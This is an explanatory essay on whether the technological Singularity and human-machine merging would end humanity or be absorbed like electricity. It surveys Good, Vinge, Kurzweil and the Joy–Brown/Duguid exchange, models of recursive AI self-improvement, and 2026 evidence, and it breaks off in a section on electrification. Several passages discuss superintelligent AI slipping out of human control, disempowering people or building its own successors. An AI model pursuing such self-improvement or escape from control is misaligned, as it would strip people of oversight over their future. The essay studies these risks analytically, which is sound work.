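# Would runaway technological change and the merging of humans with machines end humanity, or be absorbed like earlier inventions?

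## Where the question comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of it since the 1950s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book. In Kurzweil's version, people also merge with their machines. Merging means joining human minds and machines so closely that they work as one system, through implants, other links between brain and computer, or copying a mind into a computer.

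Some people think runaway technological change and the merging of humans with machines could end the human species. Others think societies would absorb these changes much as they absorbed electricity, by adjusting their institutions, habits, laws and markets. Both sides appeal to history, and sometimes to the same example, especially nuclear energy.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next one faster. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is one way to create a superintelligence, and many writers expect a superintelligence to bring on the Singularity, but they use the terms loosely and often shift from claims about one to claims about another.

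### From a remark to a forecast

The use of "singularity" for runaway technological change goes back to a conversation between John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who spent part of his last years on the theory of computing machines, died in February 1957. In his memoir *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had talked about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. The trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in the ways familiar to them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well-behaved, for instance because it grows without bound.

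The account is one sentence in a long memoir, in Ulam's words, though later writers, including Kurzweil, print it as a quotation from von Neumann. It follows von Neumann's worry that civilisation might lose interest in abstract science, and it contains nothing about thinking machines. Ulam also mentions that von Neumann expected a new calamity almost immediately after the Second World War and was, fortunately, wrong.

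The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument about machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

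Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not simply sounding an alarm. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His argument rests mostly on his definition, because a machine that is better than every human at everything is also better at designing machines. But the definition does not fix how much each new machine would improve on the last or how long each improvement would take, and an intelligence explosion requires the improvements to keep coming quickly.

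Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the event its present name and a date in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity
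- links between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open.

Vinge used an analogy to argue that faster minds would bring a break with the past. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Minds that run such experiments at far higher speeds would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high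 speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever produce a human insight.

In a parenthesis in the essay, Vinge commented on the remark Ulam had reported. He said that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed". He was referring to Gunther Stent, a biologist who had published a book on the end of progress in 1969. Vinge sketched a possible world in which hardware improves until its designers can no longer cope with the complexity of the next design, and then its performance levels off. People own very powerful machines, none of which ever becomes conscious, and live in something like a golden age in which progress has stopped.

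In this tame outcome, society survives but has more inventions than it knows what to do with, which is not quite what the optimists mean by absorption. Vinge's reason for thinking that superhuman intelligence changes the case seems to be that, as long as people do the inventing, human limits also cap the flow of inventions, so the worst that can happen in this respect is a backlog. A superhuman inventor removes that cap. It can invent a still better inventor, on a shorter timescale, and people no longer decide what to do with the results. He thought such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. According to Vinge, Stent himself had conceded the point by naming transhuman intelligence as a development that would be enough to break his projections.

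Vinge did not think anyone could stop this, because each step in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else took it first. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. He had hoped that enhancing people with computers would be clearly safer, but by the end of the essay he was not sure. One of his informal readers pointed out that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that enhanced humans would still have habits of deadly competition that evolved over millions of years.

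Merging was already one of several routes to the Singularity on Vinge's list, though the idea is often credited to Kurzweil, who made it the main route. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology, as a continuation of biological evolution, improves exponentially, and that its overall rate of change doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

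If the pace of progress doubles every decade, a decade at twice the pace of the year 2000 gives twenty years' worth of progress, the next decade at four times the pace gives forty, and ten such decades add up to about 20,500 years' worth. Half of that progress falls in the last decade, so the total depends heavily on the doubling continuing to the end.

Kurzweil set out his timetable most plainly in the questions and answers he wrote to accompany the book. Hardware and software would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s (the year usually quoted is 2029). Robots the size of blood cells would enter the body and brain through the bloodstream, keep people healthy and connect their nervous systems to computers. The non-biological part of a person's intelligence would double in capability each year while the biological part stayed the same, so the non-biological part would become dominant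 in the 2030s. It would also gain access to its own design and improve itself in ever quicker cycles. Kurzweil put the Singularity at 2045, when unenhanced people would no longer be able to follow what was happening. He estimated that the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

In this account, merging leads up to the Singularity, though a blurb for Kurzweil's book goes further and calls merging "the essence". Good's machine leaves human intelligence behind, whereas Kurzweil's people keep up because they are partly machine themselves, and only those who decline the upgrade are left behind. He called the resulting world "still human". The book reached a large audience, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported that it topped Amazon's science bestsellers. Kurzweil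 returned to the theme in a later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*.

### The exchange of 2000

The dispute over extinction and absorption took its present form five years before *The Singularity Is Near*, in response to Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of the book before publication, and it alarmed him. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule) pose a different kind of threat from earlier inventions.

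For Joy, the main difference is that one robot, engineered organism or molecular machine can copy itself and become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information. The newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone might let a small group, or one person, cause mass destruction. Governments had developed the twentieth century's worst weapons largely in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which makes it harder to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

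Joy also worried about dangers other than a replicating plague. He reprinted a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but still thought the passage had some merit. The passage describes disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, which can happen with or without extinction.

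Joy doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be the same person, or human in any sense we understand. He thought it more likely that "on this path our humanity may well be lost". To convey the size of the danger, he reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and that Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy gave no calculation behind either number, and they are best read as expressions of how worried Leslie and Kurzweil were.

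His remedy was to give up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. Kurzweil later answered that relinquishment would deprive people of large benefits and drive the work underground, leaving responsible scientists without the tools to defend everyone else.

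Joy's own essay includes one version of the answer that people will absorb the changes. He took his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil has said much the same, remarking that people objected to the plough too and that the Singularity will arrive through many small steps, each seemingly benign. Both men accept the forecast but expect people to adjust to it.

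Within weeks, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, disputed the forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) diagnosed "tunnel vision". Such forecasters, they argued, look at technology in isolation and leave out the society that shapes, slows and redirects it. They thought Joy saw technology as unstoppable because he overlooked these social forces.

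Their leading example is the home nuclear reactor. In the 1950s futurists expected every house to have one. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of the reply, traces the idea to 1940, when the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer promised household power from uranium-235, cars driven by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter, and family rockets for most journeys. Langer wrote that only "difficulties of detail" remained. As late as 1974 experts predicted some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. Protest, environmental campaigns, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulation, and treaties against the spread of weapons had intervened.

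According to Brown and Duguid, the underlying mistake is to see someone take the first step and treat all the later ones as trivial. They called this counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million" and found several examples in Joy's argument, such as the leap from a self-copying peptide (a short chain of amino acids) to a species of robots, or from computer simulations of molecular machines to molecular machines out of control.

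The nuclear example is good evidence that technological forecasts overshoot, but weaker evidence that society can restrain a dangerous technology. Langer's reactor was a promised benefit rather than a threat, and engineering problems may have stopped it as much as politics did. Brown and Duguid mention in a note that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the atomic bomb work at Los Alamos, wrote in 1945 that he and his colleagues did not expect nuclear cars or aeroplanes. Governments did build nuclear weapons in large numbers, and Joy drew his lesson from those weapons.

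The pair's example from their own time was genetically modified crops. Around 1998 the technology looked unstoppable, but soon afterwards Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and other firms faced boycotts and lawsuits. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces turned up where they should not have been. Social restraints worked in this case, and worked quickly, but they came late. Joy, drawing on an editorial by Amory and Hunter Lovins, reported that more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already contained spliced genes.

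The longer essay is more careful about self-replication. Brown and Duguid pointed out that nothing replicates on its own, because every replicator depends on an environment. A tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums was overrunning the sea floor off France and California, but only where it found a suitable niche and no predators. A virus that is too efficient kills its host and so loses its means of spreading. Artificial replicators would start out fragile and dependent on controlled conditions that people could take away. Human hosts can also organise against whatever is attacking them.

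They were least persuasive on machine intelligence. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and that robots would pose no threat at least until they could get through a committee meeting or organise a cartel. This argument relies on what machines could not do in 2000, so it has to be made again every few years, unlike the arguments about institutions and environments.

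Their last example was Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows geometrically but food only arithmetically. His assumptions implied that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid called such warnings self-unfulfilling prophecies, because they alarm society into acting, which prevents the disaster. They noted that alarm can also do harm, since Malthus's reasoning helped to justify the harsh English Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

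### What each side would have to show

The idea of a self-unfulfilling prophecy gives more reason to avoid complacency than it first appears to. If warnings sometimes help prevent disasters, a list of disasters that never happened does not prove the warners foolish, and it should not reassure a society that stops listening to them. Brown and Duguid accepted this. They hoped Joy would turn out to be wrong, said this made him all the more right to raise the alarm, and conceded that the ties between people, technology and environment do not guarantee a secure future.

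To argue that these technologies would cause extinction, Joy would have to show that each step after the frightening first one is feasible, that nothing people do along the way would interrupt the sequence, and that it would end the species. Brown and Duguid granted that the new technologies might do savage damage, but insisted that destroying society as a whole is a harm of a different order. On merging, Joy needs a reason to think that the result would replace humanity rather than continue it. In the essay, he mostly states his conviction that it would.

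The absorption side needs more than a list of failed predictions. Its examples rely on courts, regulators, consumers, protest movements and treaties to restrain technology, and all of these take time. Brown and Duguid took encouragement from the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to industrialisation with antitrust law and many new associations, but that response took years. They valued delay and hesitation in institutions because these slow a technology down. The absorption side therefore needs grounds for believing either that change will stay slow enough for such restraints to work or that people can build faster ones. It also needs to answer Vinge, because gunpowder, railways and the telegraph did not invent their own successors, and the people deciding what to do about them were always the cleverest parties involved.

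### Three separate questions

Much of the argument since then has run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether technological change will keep accelerating is a question about research, computing and economics. Forecasters claim less than the popular phrase "without limit" suggests. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite, however vertical the curve might look to people living through it, and he set an upper limit on what a computer of a given mass could do. The important question is whether acceleration will last long enough that people can no longer follow what is happening.

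Whether people will merge with machines depends on neuroscience, surgery and what people want. It could happen slowly, one implant at a time, without runaway technological change. A runaway could also happen while people and machines remain separate, as they do in Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

Neither runaway technological change nor merging with machines alone determines whether humanity survives. An engineered virus could threaten the species even without superintelligence or implants. Joy and Kurzweil agreed on this, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the danger already existed. Humanity might also survive both accelerating change and merging, as Kurzweil expects. The dispute here is partly about what "human" means. Kurzweil defines humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations, so people who have replaced most of their brains with circuitry easily qualify. For Joy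 they very likely would not, so the two men could watch the same events and disagree about whether any humans had survived.

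## How technological change could speed itself up

Most arguments that technological change will keep accelerating rely on one feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement. Researchers improve the software behind AI systems, which makes the systems more capable or lets the same chips run more of them. Some of those systems then help with AI research, so more effort goes into the next improvement.

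For AI progress to accelerate, each doubling has to take less time than the one before, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* A feedback loop alone does not guarantee this. Interest in a savings account earns interest, but at a fixed rate the balance always takes the same time to double. The paper covers three feedback loops: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it does not require building factories.

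### A worked example

Two equations are enough to show when the software loop accelerates. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let E be the total research effort put into AI software so far.

S = E^r

dE/dt = S

In the first equation, r is the number of times S doubles when E doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort quadruples the level of the software. In the second equation, AI systems do all the research, so effort builds up at a rate equal to the level of the software. The model leaves out human researchers and growth in the number of chips, so it describes what might happen after AI research is fully automated, not the situation today.

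To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software doing the work is now twice as good, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows the results for a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
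|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | about 27 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | about 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take most of a working life when r is 0.7 and about three years when r is 1.2. The loop still helps when r is 0.7, since with a fixed research team each doubling would take 2.7 times as long as the last, but progress still slows down. When r is 1, every doubling takes six months, so the intelligence explosion that Good predicted needs an r above 1.

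### How large r is

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both rates have been steady, r is the first divided by the second.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They concluded that software had probably been improving faster than research effort had been growing, which puts r above 1. In a later study of how large an explosion might be, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Progress would slow down at the low end of that range and run away very quickly at the high end.

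Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, settled on a value of 1, exactly on the dividing line. They used a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, which means software efficiency triples. They also assumed that research effort triples each year, because staff at the leading laboratories and the supply of chips for experiments have both grown at roughly that rate.

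Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of how fast software improves, which would change the answer a great deal. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Parker Whitfill and colleagues put it at 3.5 times, and a newer estimate by Ho puts it at ten times. If research effort does triple each year, these figures give values of r of about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. The estimates differ partly because Gundlach's team looked only at pretraining (the long first stage of training, usually on a huge body of text), while the two higher figures cover the whole process.

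The figure for research effort is uncertain too. Outsiders can count a laboratory's employees but not its researchers, and they have almost no data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI systems as research assistants. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame the disagreement among experts on a lack of strong evidence, and say that the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could at least ask their managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

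### Whether the curve could go to infinity

In the last column of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time if r is above 1, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that such a singularity is much harder to get than models like this one suggest.

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it is always six months, there are only twenty rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, however fast the improvements grow. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never goes below some minimum, even one day.

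A singularity requires the generation time to fall towards zero, quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who take over the work of doubling computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, computer speed in the model becomes infinite. Ord proves that the size of each improvement hardly matters in such a process. Improvements can even shrink from one round to the next, as long as their total still grows without limit.

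Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone could make the generation time arbitrarily short, and he is surely right, since training a large model takes months and making a new kind of chip takes longer. But his result still allows capabilities to grow faster than any exponential, in larger and larger jumps, when the generation time is fixed. In one of his examples, a process that would reach infinity if it were continuous becomes doubly exponential instead, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. People would find that growth just as hard to follow. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field believes capabilities would actually become infinite. Researchers use curves that reach infinity because they might fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capabilities, before some limit slows the growth.

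Kurzweil also expected growth to stay finite. Ord found that, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred a formula that gives doubly exponential growth.

In most recent models, including the one above, better software (S) means that the same chips can do the work of more researchers. Ord says this is really a labour explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. That is closer to Vinge's "weak superhumanity" than to the strong kind. Ord thinks the models may give a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody has a good way to put intelligence into the equations.

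### What could hold the loop back

An estimate of r based on past progress already includes one brake, which is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping up the doubling in the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The other brakes could make r smaller than it was in the past, or weaken the link between better AI and more research.

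Computing power is probably the most important of these. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its products. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly end up in a product. A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same chips to run their experiments on. How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how laboratories respond to price changes, but their results were inconclusive.

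Gundlach's findings suggest another way computing power could limit the loop. If software improves faster for large models than for small ones, some improvements may help only when there is enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the efficiency of the software and T is the computing power used in training. If T stays fixed, better software raises capability until A equals T and has no effect after that. They also mention a more hopeful explanation. Developers knew they would soon have more chips, so they may have looked for improvements that suit large models, and they might have found others if they had needed to.

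In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation would make economic growth accelerate, and found that a few essential tasks that machines cannot do can hold back everything else. As machines make most tasks cheap, the remaining ones take up a growing share of time and money, and the overall pace of growth comes to depend on them.

A calculation with a formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. If they make that process a million times more efficient, training needs about half as much computing power as before, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Growth speeds up for a while, then stops unless AI systems also learn to improve the other process. Some improvements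 also have low limits. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, using the chip better can at most double the program's speed.

AI systems will probably help most with tasks where it is easy to check whether an idea has worked, such as making a model run faster on given hardware. It is harder to check whether a new basic design for a model is better, so progress may stall there.

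The economist William Nordhaus asked a similar question about the whole economy in a 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* If computing can easily replace other inputs, it takes over more of the economy as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it cannot, the share of income spent on computing shrinks, and the slow-growing parts of the economy limit overall growth. Nordhaus tested this against economic statistics, checking, for instance, whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the present AI systems, so they cannot show whether the loop is now running inside the laboratories. They do show that several decades of fast and steady progress in computing had not sped up growth in the economy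 as a whole.

Some links outside the software loop can speed it up. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which laboratories spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle accelerate progress, though more slowly, even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but it cannot keep growing much faster than the economy that funds it. There are also political limits of the kind Brown and Duguid had in mind. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects.

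### The long history of growth

Growth has clearly accelerated over thousands of years, a much longer period than the decades Nordhaus looked at, and some forecasters take this as evidence that it can accelerate again. The economist Robin Hanson divided economic history into three modes of growth, each much faster than the last. When people lived by hunting and gathering, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years. After the rise of farming it doubled about every 900 years, and since the industrial revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up by a factor of around 250 the first time and around 60 the second. Hanson argued that after another transition of the same kind, the world economy would double every week to every month. He thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

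Hanson has only two transitions to go on, too few to say much about the usual size of a jump, and still less about whether there will be a third. The figures for early periods also rest on rough estimates of how many people were alive. It seems fair to conclude that growth could speed up greatly, because it has done so before, but the "week to month" figure deserves very little weight.

Michael Kremer, another economist, read the long record as a smoother process. As Ord recounts, Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This feedback loop is much like the one in AI research, and its equations also reach infinity in a finite time. But the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since, because richer people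 chose to have fewer children. The equations left out this change, which broke the link between better technology and more researchers. People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that AI systems that do research would restore the link, since a company can use its money to run more of them as fast as it can get the chips.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

The worked example assumes that when software becomes twice as efficient, research effort doubles too. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether this is true today. Their paper has nine authors, most of them economists, and Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

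They multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, the r of the worked example, which they take to be 1. The second is how much more capable AI systems become when software efficiency rises, and the third is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computing power don't grow.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many tests into one score. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, because 4.5 such increases double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

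The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up programming at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. On these figures, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, and the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6.

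Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and both the inputs and the model could be wrong. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from people judging their own work. Help with programming also speeds up only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

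The result also depends heavily on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho's newer estimate suggests, and the other inputs stay the same, the product is about 1.2 and progress is already accelerating by itself. If the gain is instead the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR in another survey, rather than fourfold, the product is well below 1 again. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining in 2026, but these estimates don't show that it was far from it.

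There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each of its engineers added to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since AI systems can write a lot of unnecessary code. A more useful measure is Anthropic's test of whether its models or human researchers made better choices about what to do next in AI research. Models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI systems are gaining some of the judgement often described as the last human advantage, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

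OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI systems for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company probably found the help valuable, since it has few chips to spare. But the figure measures computing used, not results, and the share may have started out tiny. The growth also makes r harder to estimate. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching speedup in software progress, the return to research is lower than it looks.

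Tests of AI systems working alone give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. This fits the idea that AI might accelerate in a narrow range of skills first. Computers can check answers in programming, mathematics and algorithm tuning, so AI systems can practise these skills endlessly. An acceleration confined to such skills could transform mathematics while the rest of the economy changed little. It might also spread to other skills, for instance if a system trying to do well on a test discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

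### Claims that the Singularity has begun

Several business leaders believe the Singularity has already begun. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that we had entered it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kahn (2026) writes in *Welcome to the singularity* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more cautious and placed humanity in the foothills of the Singularity.

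They do not all mean the same thing. Musk's stated reason was that AI is already superhuman at many things. That is true, but chess computers have been superhuman for decades, and Vinge had in mind a machine that surpasses people in general ability. Clark defines the Singularity as the moment when AI makes science move at a pace that people struggle to keep up with. In May he had given a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, so in October he presumably did not mean that one already existed.

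By the stricter definition, the loop had not closed by August. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and maintained the computing systems that train new models. Investors were betting that this would change, and one company, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. Their bets are not evidence that the loop works, and people who run AI companies benefit when others expect it to.

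There is a better case that Clark's definition has been met, at least in mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs, so machines are now producing results faster than people can read them. It is less clear that they are driving change faster than people can follow, because a proof that nobody has yet understood or checked changes little.

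The claim with the most numbers behind it comes from outside the AI laboratories. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". Stripe told Kahn that several of its figures had jumped since the start of the year:

- The number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up a business, more than doubled.
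- New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent on the year before, the largest increase it had ever seen.
- The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

These are large changes, and AI is a plausible cause. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of American census data found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. This is consistent with AI systems doing work that founders used to hire people to do. But Stripe's figures cover its own customers, so they also depend on how well it competes with other payment companies and which kinds of business choose it. More people may also be starting firms because they cannot find a job.

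Even if AI explains the whole increase, that would show only that AI has made it easier to start a business, which could be a one-off gain. The feedback loop requires AI to make AI research faster, and Stripe has no figures on that. One good year also cannot show acceleration, because growth would have to keep getting faster from year to year and across the economy.

Other evidence from the same year shows little sign of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Stripe counted new businesses and the survey covered established ones, so both findings could be right.

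## How societies absorbed electricity, and whether AI is following the same course

AI may have done little for most established firms so far, and electricity looked much the same in 1900. Power stations had been running for almost twenty years by then, yet there was little sign that they had made business more efficient. Electricity later transformed manufacturing, which makes it the usual example of absorption. Much of absorption is diffusion, the spread of an invention into use.

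### Forty years from the power station to the electric factory

The economic historian Paul David studied electrification to understand why computers had not made the economy noticeably more productive. He compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories (David 1990). Electrification took about another two decades to reach the halfway mark. In an earlier version of the argument, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

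The delay had a lot to do with the layout of factories. According to History News Network, a single huge steam engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners built their factories on many floors around the engine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, whether or not this suited the work.

Factories that replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else made almost no measurable gain, according to Buteau in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

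To get the full benefit of electric motors, a factory owner also needed a different building and people who knew how to organise production in it. If his steam plant still worked, he had a good reason to wait. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War, roughly forty years after the first power stations. They attributed this to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker.

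David himself warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken too literally. But it still seems right that an invention useful almost everywhere may need changes almost everywhere before it pays off. Better electric motors, for example, would not have been enough without redesigned factories.

### Who paid for the first Industrial Revolution

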